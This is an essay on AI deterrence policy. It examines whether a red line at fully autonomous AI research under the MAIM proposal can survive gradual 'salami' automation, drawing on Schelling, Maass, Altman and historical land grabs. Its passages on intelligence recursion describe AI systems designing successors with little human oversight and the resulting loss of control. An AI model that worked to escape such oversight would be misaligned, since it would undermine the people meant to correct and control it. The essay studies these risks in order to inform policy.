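# Gradual automation of AI research and the problem of small steps towards a deterrence red line

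## The red line on fully autonomous AI research

Several proposals for keeping the peace between states that compete over artificial intelligence depend on one state threatening to respond if a rival crosses a red line. The best-known candidate for that line is fully autonomous AI research, the point at which AI systems design, build and train their own successors with no human work. Under these proposals, a state that saw a rival reach that point would have grounds to sabotage the rival's project. Critics reply that developers will get there gradually. Companies hand research over to AI task by task, and each handover looks much like the one before, so a rival government may never find a clear moment to act. Strategists have long called gains made in such small steps "salami tactics".

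Whether the critics are right depends on how deterrence and AI laboratories work. The way laboratories work has changed a good deal since the argument began in spring 2025.

### What a threat has to do

Deterring someone means discouraging them from an action by threatening to make it more damaging to them or less rewarding. The deterrer is the side that issues the threat, and the mover is the side whose steps the deterrer wants to stop, though much of the literature says "aggressor" instead of "mover". *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the leading AI deterrence proposal, uses Taiwan as an example. David Abecassis wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In the example, China is the mover and the United States is the deterrer. The red line, which Washington implies without spelling out, is a large-scale attack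 on the island, and the threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic harm. The threat works only if it is credible, which means Beijing must believe that Washington could carry it out and would do so despite the harm to itself.

Threats can deter by denial or by punishment. With denial, the deterrer makes the action likely to fail, for instance by arming the victim beforehand. With punishment, the action may well succeed, but the deterrer harms the actor in some other way, such as through sanctions. According to Schaub (2009), deterrence succeeds when the threat lowers the expected value of defiance below that of compliance. Denial does this by reducing the benefits of defiance, and punishment by adding to its harms.

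Whether a threat deters depends heavily on how likely the mover thinks the deterrer is to carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that certain success is worth 100 to the mover and holding back is worth 60. Sabotage that halves the chance of success lowers the value of defiance to 50, and sanctions that subtract 60 lower it to 40. Either threat is enough if the mover is certain the deterrer will act. But if the mover puts that chance at one in four, defiance is worth 87.5 under the threat of sabotage and 85 under the threat of sanctions, so the mover goes ahead.

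### How a new model gets made

The red line concerns AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI models. This work usually starts with a question, such as whether a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. Researchers design an experiment, write the code, run it on a small model, read the results and decide what to include in the next large model. In pre-training, a large cluster of chips then adjusts that model for weeks or months until it predicts its training data well. In post-training, developers use worked examples and rewards to teach the model to follow instructions and finish tasks. Engineers also write software that lets the finished model use tools, which can considerably improve its abilities after training.

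AI need not take over all these jobs at once, and the people who do them mostly expect that it won't. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Fifteen drew some distinction between having ideas and executing them, such as choosing experiments versus implementing them, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Seventeen described a gradual path, which the paper divides into three stages. AI first speeds up researchers who still oversee everything, then handles whole sub-tasks while people keep the general direction, and finally runs complete research cycles alone. A researcher at a leading company complained of an "all or nothing view" of self-improvement, in which somebody one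 day tries it and gets it working, when the change looked "much more gradual" to them. The sample was small and not random (157 of the 182 people invited did not take part), so the interviews show how these researchers picture the path but cannot establish that it will be gradual.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal at the centre of the dispute comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a supplier of training data. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can still destroy the other after being struck first.

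Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Their options range from covert interference to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities that put other assets at risk. Most of these are deterrence by denial, because they target the project itself, while the wider hostilities are deterrence by punishment.

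Unlike a nuclear power, which can wait for the missiles and then retaliate, a state relying on MAIM has to act before the harm is done. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore describe MAIM as preemption and deny that it depends on retaliation. But to preempt, a state has to judge how far a rival's work has progressed, which is much harder than knowing whether a missile is in the air.

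The paper's larger worry is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It singles out automated research because an "intelligence recursion" (a recursion, for short) is, in its view, the most likely way to get there. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI that can do first-rate AI research. Even if progress overall became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. At that pace, a lead of a few months would no longer be tolerable. As Hendrycks put it in a reply to critics, a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability once a recursion is running, and this is what makes attempting one a bid for dominance where other AI development might not be. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which Hendrycks and his two co-authors wrote for TIME, makes the same case to a general audience. It argues that the first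 nation to automate AI research would hold an expanding lead in both attack and defence, and that its rivals might threaten sabotage rather than cede power.

Hendrycks and Khoja also fear that nobody would control the result, because people would oversee little of what the AI systems did while designing their successors. Both think that even allies of the state responsible would therefore have reason for grave concern.

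Sixteen of the transcripts that Field and colleagues collected contain technical reasons for scepticism about explosive growth, and computing power appears as a limiting factor in eleven. If the sceptics are right, full automation is a poor reason to risk a war, even when a rival can clearly see it coming.

### Where the definition puts the line

Hendrycks and colleagues define a recursion as fully autonomous AI R&D, which they distinguish from "current AI-assisted AI R&D". Current practice clearly falls outside this definition, but the definition includes no markers for the levels of automation between the two.

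Much AI research could fall between a fully autonomous recursion and the AI-assisted research of March 2025. In one possible laboratory, AI agents propose most of the experiments, write all the code and launch the training runs, while a dozen people read a summary each week and approve the plan. This does not strictly meet the definition of a recursion, because humans still do some of the work, but it does not much resemble the AI-assisted research of March 2025 either. The meaning of "current" also changes over time, since what counts as ordinary assistance in one year would have looked like a large step towards autonomy a year or two earlier. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) already describe the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering as crucial, and suggest that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably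 visible.

Hendrycks and his co-authors have since said more about the endpoint, but have not defined the steps leading up to it. The appendix to their MAIM paper lists fully autonomous AI R&D as a "critical capability", alongside highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. Hendrycks later gave a more concrete example of a red line, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and stressed that this is an application of AI. A model might be able to do research unaided well before anyone lets it, so a government worried about the capability would want test results, while one worried about the application would want to know what the data centres are doing.

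A decent reason for putting the line so late is that the final handover may suddenly speed up research in a way the earlier ones did not. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed argued that once models can judge their own answers well enough, human time, now a key constraint on progress, "will drop out". Another expected that people would be the bottleneck at the last stage and that companies would try to remove them by all means. If the final handover does have this effect, the danger begins near full automation, and an earlier line would forbid a great deal of harmless work.

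### The salami objection and the seven conditions

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, published on 2 April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney wrote that MAIM has a "salami slicing problem" because AI development contains nothing as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. They asked at what level China should say that the United States has gone too far if it moves towards superintelligence gradually. Hendrycks put the line at the fleet of thousands of AIs, adding that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

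Nine days after that article, Abecassis took up the fleet example and stated the objection precisely. The first part is strategic. An actor can advance in increments that make it hard ever to justify saying the red line has been crossed, and Ukraine and Taiwan are the familiar examples. The second part is that progress towards self-improving AI is already under way, and that the speedup the best models give AI researchers "will increase smoothly over time". The essay offers no measurements for this second claim, and the objection is only as strong as the evidence that automation proceeds smoothly.

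Abecassis makes a separate objection, easily confused with the salami objection, that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. That may be a fair answer about speed after the line is crossed, but it doesn't address a slow approach to the line. A fleet of thousands of fully autonomous AI researchers would be hard to mistake for anything else, but a company can add AI researchers a few hundred at a time and gradually reduce human supervision until they are fully autonomous.

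The objection belongs to a checklist that Abecassis draws from the scholarship on deterrence, in particular from the work of the political scientist Michael Mazarr. Deterrence succeeds when:

1. the mover cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterrer can monitor the line;
3. the deterrer can communicate the line clearly;
4. the deterrer's capability to respond is credible;
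5. the deterrer's will to respond is credible;
6. the threatened cost exceeds the mover's potential net gain;
7. the mover is sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits.

Small steps do the most damage to the conditions that concern the red line itself, which is where Abecassis places the objection. One of these conditions is that actors can't get around the line. If most of the advantage of automated research arrives while a few people are still involved, an actor can gain that advantage, and so bring about the outcome the line is meant to prevent, without crossing it. The actor could stop short of full automation or keep a few staff to approve what the machines have decided.

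Gradual automation also makes the red line harder to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM needs rivals to observe each other's progress, and that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. When automation is gradual, the difference between a laboratory that has automated nearly everything and one that has automated everything may only be who signs off on an experiment. A foreign intelligence service could count the chips correctly and still miss this difference. MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular because a state would have to enforce a line it cannot monitor to gain the access it needs to monitor it.

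The World Economic Forum's *The keys to preventing conflict between countries* (2018) reports that clear and consistent messages are essential to deterrence and that rivals may misread half-hearted commitments. "No fully autonomous AI research" is easy to state, but two governments can agree on it and still disagree about every case short of the extreme. A more precise line has a different problem. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the abstract risk behind it. For example, a score on a published test is easy to announce and fairly easy to check, but a rival can easily stay under it while the danger grows by some other route. This loophole may offset what the deterrer gains in clarity.

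Small steps also weaken a rival's will to enforce the red line, although Abecassis discusses will mainly in connection with the diplomatic and military risks of open attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". They think a state would be more likely to take that risk if a rival's AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle in which AI keeps building better AI. A state automating its AI research knows that a long series of modest handovers keeps the activity looking harmless for as long as possible.

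The remaining conditions also have problems, but gradual automation does not cause them. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined project, and that doubt would apply equally if automation came overnight. The potential gains from superintelligence are enormous at any pace, and a government that ignores consequences will ignore them whether the steps are large or small. Gradual automation might even help the deterrer a little by giving it more time to prepare its means of attack.

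Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise lines announced in advance, so a blurred line may still be useful. The question is whether a red line at full automation of AI research would deter an actor who approaches it gradually.

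## What salami tactics are

The term "salami tactics" dates back at least to the late 1940s (Maass, *Salami Tactics*, 2021). Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communists, claimed that he had beaten his domestic rivals by inciting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". In his account the rivals expelled their own members, and each expulsion presumably left fewer people to object to the next.

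The economist Thomas Schelling (1966) applied the idea to the Cold War in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. He treated salami tactics as a way to get around commitments, the promises and threats that bind a state to respond if a rival takes a particular action.

### The child at the water's edge

Schelling joked that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his bare feet in it, since he is not yet "in" the water. If the parent allows that, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. Next he wades about without going any deeper. While the parent is deciding whether this is different, he goes a little deeper and argues that it averages out because he keeps coming back. Before long he is swimming, and the parent is only telling him not to go out of sight.

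The parent's rule clearly covered swimming but did not define what counted as being in the water. After the first concession, the child also compares each new step with the last one instead of with the rule, so every step looks tiny.

In Schelling's view, most commitments between states are weakened by ambiguity in their details. Sometimes the ambiguity is deliberate. The Eisenhower administration announced that it might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast held by Chiang Kai-shek's forces, depending on whether the attack looked like the prelude to an assault on Formosa (now Taiwan). More often, the commitment is ambiguous because nobody could define every case in advance. A government may be sincere about defending a border, but it won't start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across. The commitment applies only above some threshold,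 and usually neither side knows exactly where that threshold is.

A mover can exploit this by stopping a convoy or flying over a border and, if it meets resistance, calling the incident an accident. If nobody objects, it repeats the act on a larger scale and eventually treats the practice as a right. The tactic works best when there is no sharp line between minor and major offences, because the mover can start with something too small to provoke a reaction and increase it "by imperceptible degrees". Schelling adds that steady pressure can have the same effect without any distinct steps. For example, a landlord who wants a tenant out does better to turn off the water and electricity than to throw the furniture into the street, because there is no particular day on which the tenant's discomfort calls for a violent response.

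Schelling did not think the tactic always worked. He believed that the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba for a long time without realising how much the United States would tolerate, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold. A vague threshold can therefore also hurt the side taking the small steps, which may cross it unknowingly.

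### Maass's definition

Maass found that later writers mostly used the term loosely, so he defined salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation.

The central term is "fait accompli". *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, by the political scientist Dan Altman (2018), gives the clearest account of it, using the example of an armed robber who wants a man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it, which is brute force, or demand it at gunpoint, which is coercion. He can also grab the wallet and bet that its owner won't attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli. Because the robber is trying to avoid a fight, he can only take something the owner would not fight over. He needs no credible threat to take it, though one may help him keep it.

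In Maass's account, each gain must also be small enough that the mover does not expect major retaliation, and the two sides must be lasting rivals who see one side's gain as the other's loss. The mover must also have the prospect of repeating the move. It does not need a plan, because one success may suggest the next. It also does not have to succeed more than once, since Maass defines salami tactics as a policy and not an outcome. A state that gives up after its first slice meets a firm response has still used the tactic.

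To work out when a state would choose this policy, Maass sets out a game with two moves. The mover decides whether to launch a fait accompli, and the deterrer then either accepts it or retaliates. A mover that expects acceptance should go ahead when

i + x > c

where i is the influence it gains at once, x is the value of the further gains it expects to follow, and c is the cost of the step. The deterrer accepts when retaliating would cost more than it could expect to save. From these two decisions Maass derives five conditions that make the tactic attractive:

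1. retaliation would be costly for the deterrer;
2. the deterrer is unlikely to be able to reverse the gain;
3. the step is cheap for the mover;
4. the deterrer has little fear of further losses;
5. the mover expects further gains.

### Spanish Florida

Maass's fullest example is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. American presidents wanted the territory because its Gulf coast controlled the mouths of several rivers that carried American exports. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent, William Wykoff, to stir up revolt in West Florida. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison announced the annexation of the surrounding district a month later. In March 1812 a band of 79 men gathered by another American agent took the border town of Fernandina and Amelia Island in East Florida. The garrison at Mobile surrendered to American forces in April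 1813. In the spring of 1818 General Andrew Jackson, who had orders to deal with the Seminoles, seized every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida the following year.

Spain stood to lose much more by retaliating than by giving up Florida. Civil war had left it unprepared to fight, and rebels were winning across its South American empire. In October 1818 the European powers agreed not to help it militarily. Two months later John Quincy Adams, the American secretary of state, startled the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, by threatening to recognise the new Latin American republics, a step Spain dreaded.

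Spain also could not easily have reversed its losses, because it would have had to rebuild its authority over a territory where it held only one outpost by the summer of 1818. Adams warned Onís that without an early settlement, Spain would have no part of Florida left to cede.

The steps required very little of the United States. Madison began in West Florida with one man, and local rebels and frontier adventurers did most of the early work. Even Jackson's campaign started with only a little over a thousand men, and the garrisons at St. Marks and Pensacola surrendered without a fight.

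American leaders also tried to calm Spanish fears of further losses. When Britain protested at the seizures in East Florida, Madison disavowed his agent, but he told the governor of Georgia not to make the rebels return the land. President James Monroe rebuked Jackson so convincingly that Onís believed the general had acted on his own. The Americans said they were defending themselves against pirates and raiders, and offered Spain a fixed border with its Mexican territories.

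The case fits the model least well on these reassurances. Maass shows that American leaders wanted to reduce Spanish fears, but there is little evidence that they succeeded. Spanish leaders recognised American conduct as "Machiavellian" and made a firm boundary their key demand, which suggests that they expected more trouble. Spain's weakness probably explains its surrender better than any reassurance does.

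There is little doubt that the United States wanted more territory. Madison told both his agents to start in West Florida and then move on to East Florida. Six years after the United States gave up any claim to Texas in its treaty with Spain, Adams told the American minister to Mexico to raise the idea of moving the border into Texas.

The fourth and fifth conditions are in tension, because the mover must have large ambitions while its rival believes they are small. Maass warns that a state that grabs too often or too brazenly will look like one that must be stopped almost regardless of the consequences. The mover therefore has to consider the pace of its steps as well as their size.

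Maass chose cases that closely fitted the model's assumptions and left cases of restraint for future research. Florida therefore illustrates how the five conditions can work together, but it doesn't show how often states in the same position choose restraint.

### Russia and the South China Sea

Maass's second case is Russia. In 2008 it detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war. In 2014 it annexed Crimea and started a separatist war in eastern Ukraine. The deterrer in Maass's analysis is the United States, which had to decide how much to risk for distant countries.

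A slice is small only in relation to what the deterrer would fight for, and it can be a large loss for the country that suffers it. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas, 2022) puts Ukraine's loss in Crimea at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty. American leaders quickly decided that they would not fight Russia over Crimea. Russian soldiers in unmarked uniforms had seized the parliament, airports and military bases so fast that only a war could have dislodged them. President Vladimir Putin described them as local self-defence groups and later admitted that they were Russian soldiers.

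By 2014, however, Russia could hardly hope to look harmless, because it had taken territory from another neighbour only six years earlier. Maass thinks Putin probably expected sanctions and went ahead anyway. His model allows for this. A mover that is sure of retaliation should still act when

(1 − v)(i + x) > c + u

where v is the chance that retaliation reverses the gain and u is the punishment it inflicts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the present and future gains are worth 100, the step costs 15 and the punishment costs 50. If the deterrer has a one-in-ten chance of reversing the gain, the mover weighs 90 against 65 and goes ahead. If the chance rises to four in ten, the mover weighs 60 against 65 and holds back, although the punishment is the same. With Crimea, the punishment was heavy and the chance of reversal was small. Russia's prime minister estimated that sanctions had cost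 the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, and Russia kept the peninsula.

Inkstick Media's *Beneath the State* contrasts the earlier seizures with the much larger full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. This time the United States responded differently and kept Ukraine supplied with arms and aid. The comparison is rough, since Ukraine was also far better able to resist by then, but it fits the idea that there is a limit to how large each step can be.

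China has expanded its influence in the South China Sea with patrols and construction around the Spratly Islands. In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, then the nominee for US secretary of state, told the Senate that Washington would have to signal to China that it must stop building islands and could not have access to the islands. Altman cites the remark as an example of relying too much on coercion. Some of the islands already existed, so keeping China off them meant making it give something up. Schelling called this "compellence" and thought it generally harder than deterrence, because the side making the threat has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way.

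### Similar behaviour that is not a salami tactic

Several other kinds of behaviour resemble salami tactics, and they often occur together.

A slice differs from a single fait accompli in that the mover expects the gain to open the way to another. Maass leaves out isolated episodes such as Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh, because the prospect of repetition is essential to his concept. A state that wanted only one island may have carried out a fait accompli by taking it, but it was not using salami tactics.

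Gray-zone action is a much wider category. It covers nearly anything a state does to compete with a rival while staying below the level that would bring open war or a committed response, and Maass complains that so broad a term gives policymakers little precise guidance. A salami slice leaves a changed state of affairs that remains after the state stops acting, whereas much gray-zone action does not. If a state builds an artificial island and then stops building, the island is still there. If it spreads propaganda during a rival's election and then stops, there may be damage, but it has gained no new possession that the rival must either accept or take back.

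Probing is harder to separate from salami tactics, because Schelling describes it as the way erosion often begins. A state that sends a patrol over a disputed border may only want to learn whether anyone will react. The difference shows when nobody does, because a state that only wanted information can withdraw, while a state that is slicing will stay or come back with a larger patrol. A probe can also turn into a slice within days. Maass points out that a failed fait accompli, like a probe, still teaches the mover something about how much its rival cares.

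The remaining case is unplanned drift, in which steps add up although nobody took them in order to erode a red line. States do expand in this way. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson emphasises the influence of minor actors on the edges of empires. Leaders are more likely to accept these actors' conquests when keeping them looks safe. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that attempts to seize small territories since 1945 often stem from career incentives within militaries.

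One can tell drift from design by asking what the mover would have done if there had been no deterrer. If it would have taken steps of the same size in the same order, it was not choosing them to stay below a threshold, but if it would have taken everything at once, the small steps were a tactic. Florida fits the second case fairly well. Before Madison's piecemeal campaign, Jefferson had considered conquering the whole territory under the cover of a British alliance, but he lost that option when relations with Britain soured. Jackson's invasion is less certain because he exceeded his orders, though Monroe and Adams deliberately used his conquests in their negotiations.

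This last distinction matters for deterrence. A government that is slicing may stop if its rival makes a better threat, but the threat may never influence an officer who is thinking about promotion. The distinction also matters for AI, since a company might automate its research step by step for commercial reasons, without thinking about another country's red line.

### Red lines that are easy to get round

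*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes an international crisis as a contest over red lines. The challenger looks for gains it can make by fait accompli, and its adversary sets red lines to prevent them. Many scholars have instead seen a crisis as a contest of resolve, won by the side that convinces the other it is more willing to fight. In Altman's account, states in crises look for gray areas and other weak points in a red line, then take as much as they can without crossing it and openly firing on the other side. His case studies are the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His 2018 article *Advancing without Attacking* covers the same theme.

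Unclear lines are the most obvious ones to exploit. If two governments disagree about where their border runs, one can move its soldiers forward and claim they are still on its own territory. A line can also be clear in most places but leave something out. Altman's geographic example is an island between the core territories of two states, which a threat to defend the mainland may not clearly cover.

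Schelling's account also includes lines that have no natural stopping point. A rule against "excessive" patrols, for example, has no clear point at which it is broken, unlike a rule against firing the first shot. The probes and supposed accidents he describes exploit the fact that a deterrer may be unable to show who did something or whether they meant it, and so may hesitate even when its line is precise. For a few weeks, Russia's use of unmarked uniforms in Crimea made it harder to prove whose troops were there.

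Altman tested the geographical part of his argument against data on every land grab since 1918, meaning every attempt to seize a small part of another state's territory by fait accompli. Two-thirds of them targeted a gray area, either the awkward kind of island or an ambiguous stretch of border. That is probably much more than chance would produce, since most of the world's borders are not seriously in doubt. He also found that gray areas made it easier for a state to gain territory without provoking war.

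The presence of troops seems to matter too. Colas, drawing on Altman's research, reports that most faits accomplis since 1990 took place in territory without a garrison. Altman believes that soldiers deter a grab by making a clash more likely. Colas notes that states may also station troops in the places they value most, in which case part of the pattern would reflect how little they cared about the ungarrisoned places.

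### How often small gains succeed

States have gained territory by fait accompli far more often than by threat. Between 1918 and 2016, they seized territory by fait accompli 112 times, while publicly declared threats led a state to hand over territory only 13 times. These totals come from Altman's 2017 article *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, as quoted in *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* in The National Interest.

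The ratio shows which method produced more gains, but not how often either method succeeded. Calculating that would require knowing how many land grabs failed and how many threats went unanswered. The ratio also leaves out grabs that states considered but dropped because deterrence worked. Each entry in the data is a single seizure, so the figures do not show how often a series of seizures achieved what the mover wanted. They are good evidence that one small seizure can succeed, but much weaker evidence about salami tactics as a whole.

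Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Large conquests have become less common since 1945 while small, targeted seizures have continued, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the book from the Dartmouth College institute where he was once a fellow. The notice adds that miscalculated faits accomplis have sparked many of the wars since 1945. Altman's 2018 slides give two examples between nuclear powers, the clash between China and the Soviet Union over Zhenbao Island in 1969 and the one between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. Colas also reports from Altman's research that a vigorous military response during a grab is often enough to make it fail.

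Such responses to island grabs have been rare. Altman counted 36 between 1918 and 2018, and only the one in the Falklands led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them.

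## Why a deterrer lets small steps pass

A deterrer can make a sensible choice at every step and still lose everything it meant to protect. For example, in a small model with invented numbers, the mover wants something worth 100 to the deterrer and takes it in ten slices of 10. After each slice, the deterrer either accepts the loss or responds. The deterrer loses 30 by responding, but it recovers the slice just taken and stops the mover for good. It does not recover slices it accepted earlier.

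If the mover tried to seize everything at once, the deterrer would respond, giving up 30 to save 100. If the mover takes only one of ten equal slices, the deterrer would be giving up 30 to save 10, so it doesn't respond. The same is true of each of the other nine slices. A deterrer that weighs each slice alone therefore never responds, and loses all 100.

The mover's advantage comes partly from going first, which leaves the deterrer to start any fight that follows. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about strategy, quotes an old description of the fait accompli as "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate".

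### Looking ahead

A less short-sighted deterrer also counts the slices still to come. Suppose it believes, with probability p, that the mover will go on to take everything, and that otherwise the mover will stop where it is. At the first slice, a response saves 10 for certain and another 90 with probability p, so it pays when

10 + 90p > 30

or when p is more than about 0.22. A deterrer that sees even a one-in-four chance of losing everything should respond to the very first slice. If it lets that slice pass, it needs to be surer the next time, because there is less left to save.

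| Slice being taken | Most that a response can save | Belief (p) above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 30 | never (breaks even at certainty) |
| 9 | 20 | never |
| 10 | 10 | never |

After seven slices only 30 remains, which equals the deterrer's loss from responding. From then on, responding cannot leave the deterrer better off, even if it is certain of the mover's plans.

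Meanwhile, the deterrer learns more about those plans with each slice. A mover that wants everything always takes the next slice, whereas a mover with limited aims may stop. Suppose a limited mover has an even chance of stopping after each slice. Every further slice then doubles the odds that the mover wants everything. A deterrer that began 1 per cent sure of this would be 14 per cent sure at the fifth slice and 84 per cent sure at the tenth. It would still never respond, because the loss it can expect to prevent, even counting the extra slices a limited mover might take, peaks at about 27 at the seventh slice and then falls as less of the stake remains.

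A more suspicious deterrer, 10 per cent sure at the start, does respond, but not immediately. By the second slice, it can expect to lose about 33 if it never acts, which is more than the 30 it would lose by acting. But waiting is better still, because the mover may stop on its own and the deterrer would then not need to act. The best time to respond is the fourth slice, when the deterrer is 47 per cent sure and has already lost 30 from the slices so far. So some delay is reasonable even for a deterrer that intends to act.

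In *Salami Tactics*, Maass gives a more general form of the deterrer's choice. It accepts a slice when

r > v(i + y)

where r is the cost of retaliating, v the chance that retaliation works, i the loss from this slice and y the further loss the deterrer expects. The numbers above set r at 30 and v at 1. If retaliation works only half the time, the deterrer needs to be 56 per cent sure at the first slice, and responding stops paying after four slices instead of seven.

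Because so much depends on what the deterrer expects, reassurances like those the United States offered Spain can help the mover. They do so partly by giving arguments to those in the deterrer's government who would rather do nothing. However, Maass notes that leaders in a rivalry tend to overestimate the other side's ambitions, partly because people readily blame hostile intent for what circumstances may explain. Leaders are also slow to accept a loss as the new normal. Real governments may therefore respond earlier than the model implies, and sometimes to a mover that was about to stop.

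### Reputation

In the model, the dispute is the only one the deterrer will ever have. In practice other rivals are watching, and a firm response to the first step may discourage them from challenging the deterrer. If that benefit is worth more than 20, the deterrer should respond at once, even if it is sure that this mover will go no further.

Maass accepts that reputation can matter in this way, but expects a deterrer to lack the will to fight over minor interests unless its leaders care more about their standing as protectors than about the material stakes. Responding also uses resources. If a deterrer faces five rivals and has the resources for only two responses, fighting the first two may encourage the other three to move.

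A mover can also erode the deterrer's reputation one slice at a time. Suppose that reputation is worth 60 and erodes evenly over the ten slices. The deterrer then loses 16 with each slice instead of 10, still well short of 30. War on the Rocks describes North Korea's small-scale violence as an effort to erode the credibility of American deterrence, and quotes Schelling's remark that salami tactics make a commitment look "porous and infirm". Concern for its reputation would lead the deterrer to respond only if its other rivals would treat a single lapse as a serious failure, which is less likely when the mover keeps its slices small and deniable.

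### Commitment devices and tripwires

A deterrer could commit in advance to responding, so that it has no choice to make at each small step. Some threats are credible without such a commitment. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had relied on calculations to decide. Going to war over Poland was a matter of policy, so a rival could more reasonably doubt that Britain would do it.

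Slantchev's course notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), analyze a crisis in which two players choose whether to escalate. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither commits in advance, each player escalates one time in five and loses 0.2 on average. But if one player first destroys its own means of backing down, the other must choose between losing 1 and losing 5, so it backs down.

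In the slice model, the equivalent device would respond automatically to the first slice. The mover would know it could not keep its gain of 10, and the deterrer would never have to lose the 30.

The device's trigger is hard to set. If it reacts only to a large attack, the mover can stay below the threshold by taking small steps. If it is sensitive enough to catch a single small step, it will sometimes react to something innocent. If that happened once in ten years, the deterrer would lose an average of 3 a year to false alarms, and in a nuclear stand-off one such mistake could be fatal. Slantchev describes how the United States handled this problem with the bombers it kept in the air during the Cold War. In a crisis they flew towards their targets but had to wait at set points outside Soviet territory for an explicit order to attack. This made the system safer by returning the decision to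 people.

A government can also hand the decision to somebody less tempted to back down. There were serious proposals to give the Germans direct control of NATO nuclear weapons in Europe, because a threat to use them against invading Soviet forces would be more believable from Germans than from Americans. This works only if the rival believes that the government has given up control, and Slantchev warns that a leader used to totalitarian rule may not believe it.

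Stationing troops in the path of an attack is a less mechanical device. According to Slantchev, American forces in Cold War Europe had two functions. As "plate glass", they ensured that the Soviet Union could attack only in strength, which would make its intentions clear. As a tripwire, they made it very hard for Washington to stay out once Americans had died. In the slice model, plate glass prevents the attacker from taking thin slices, and a tripwire removes the deterrer's option of accepting a slice.

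In the doctoral dissertation *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, Slack (2018) examines whether a tripwire can work without a nuclear threat behind it. Slack defines a tripwire as a combat force too small to defend the territory, but whose soldiers' deaths would anger the public at home so much that the government would have to fight. In Slack's theory, a tripwire works only if the government can also send enough forces afterwards to stop the attacker from keeping what it took.

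Slack's three main cases broadly fit. In Chad, Libya repeatedly chose conventional war when French combat troops were absent and held back when they were present. Greece had troops on Cyprus in 1974 but no realistic way to reinforce them, and Turkey attacked them directly and took the north of the island. During the crises of the 1950s, American naval patrols in the Taiwan Strait, backed by strong forces nearby, kept China from attempting to invade Taiwan.

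The tripwires were far less effective at deterring smaller attacks. Libya bombed Chadian towns and fought through proxies while French troops were in the country. In 1958 China shelled the island of Quemoy, where the only Americans were advisers. The United States began escorting supply ships to the island, but kept its own ships three miles from the shore. When the second convoy landed, Chinese gunners waited two hours to make sure the American ships were not coming closer, and then shelled the harbour.

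Slack acknowledges that a few cases cannot prove the theory. The Taiwan evidence is also hard to interpret because the United States made nuclear threats in two of the three crises, although Slack argues that these threats do not explain the changes in Chinese behaviour. The study gives fair support to the idea that a well-backed tripwire discourages a large attack, and it suggests that a determined mover will turn to smaller attacks instead.

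One of Slack's suggestions, having troops patrol at irregular times, does raise the risk of each slice, because a mover planning a small raid cannot be sure of avoiding the patrols. It does so only where the mover uses armed force in places the troops might be.

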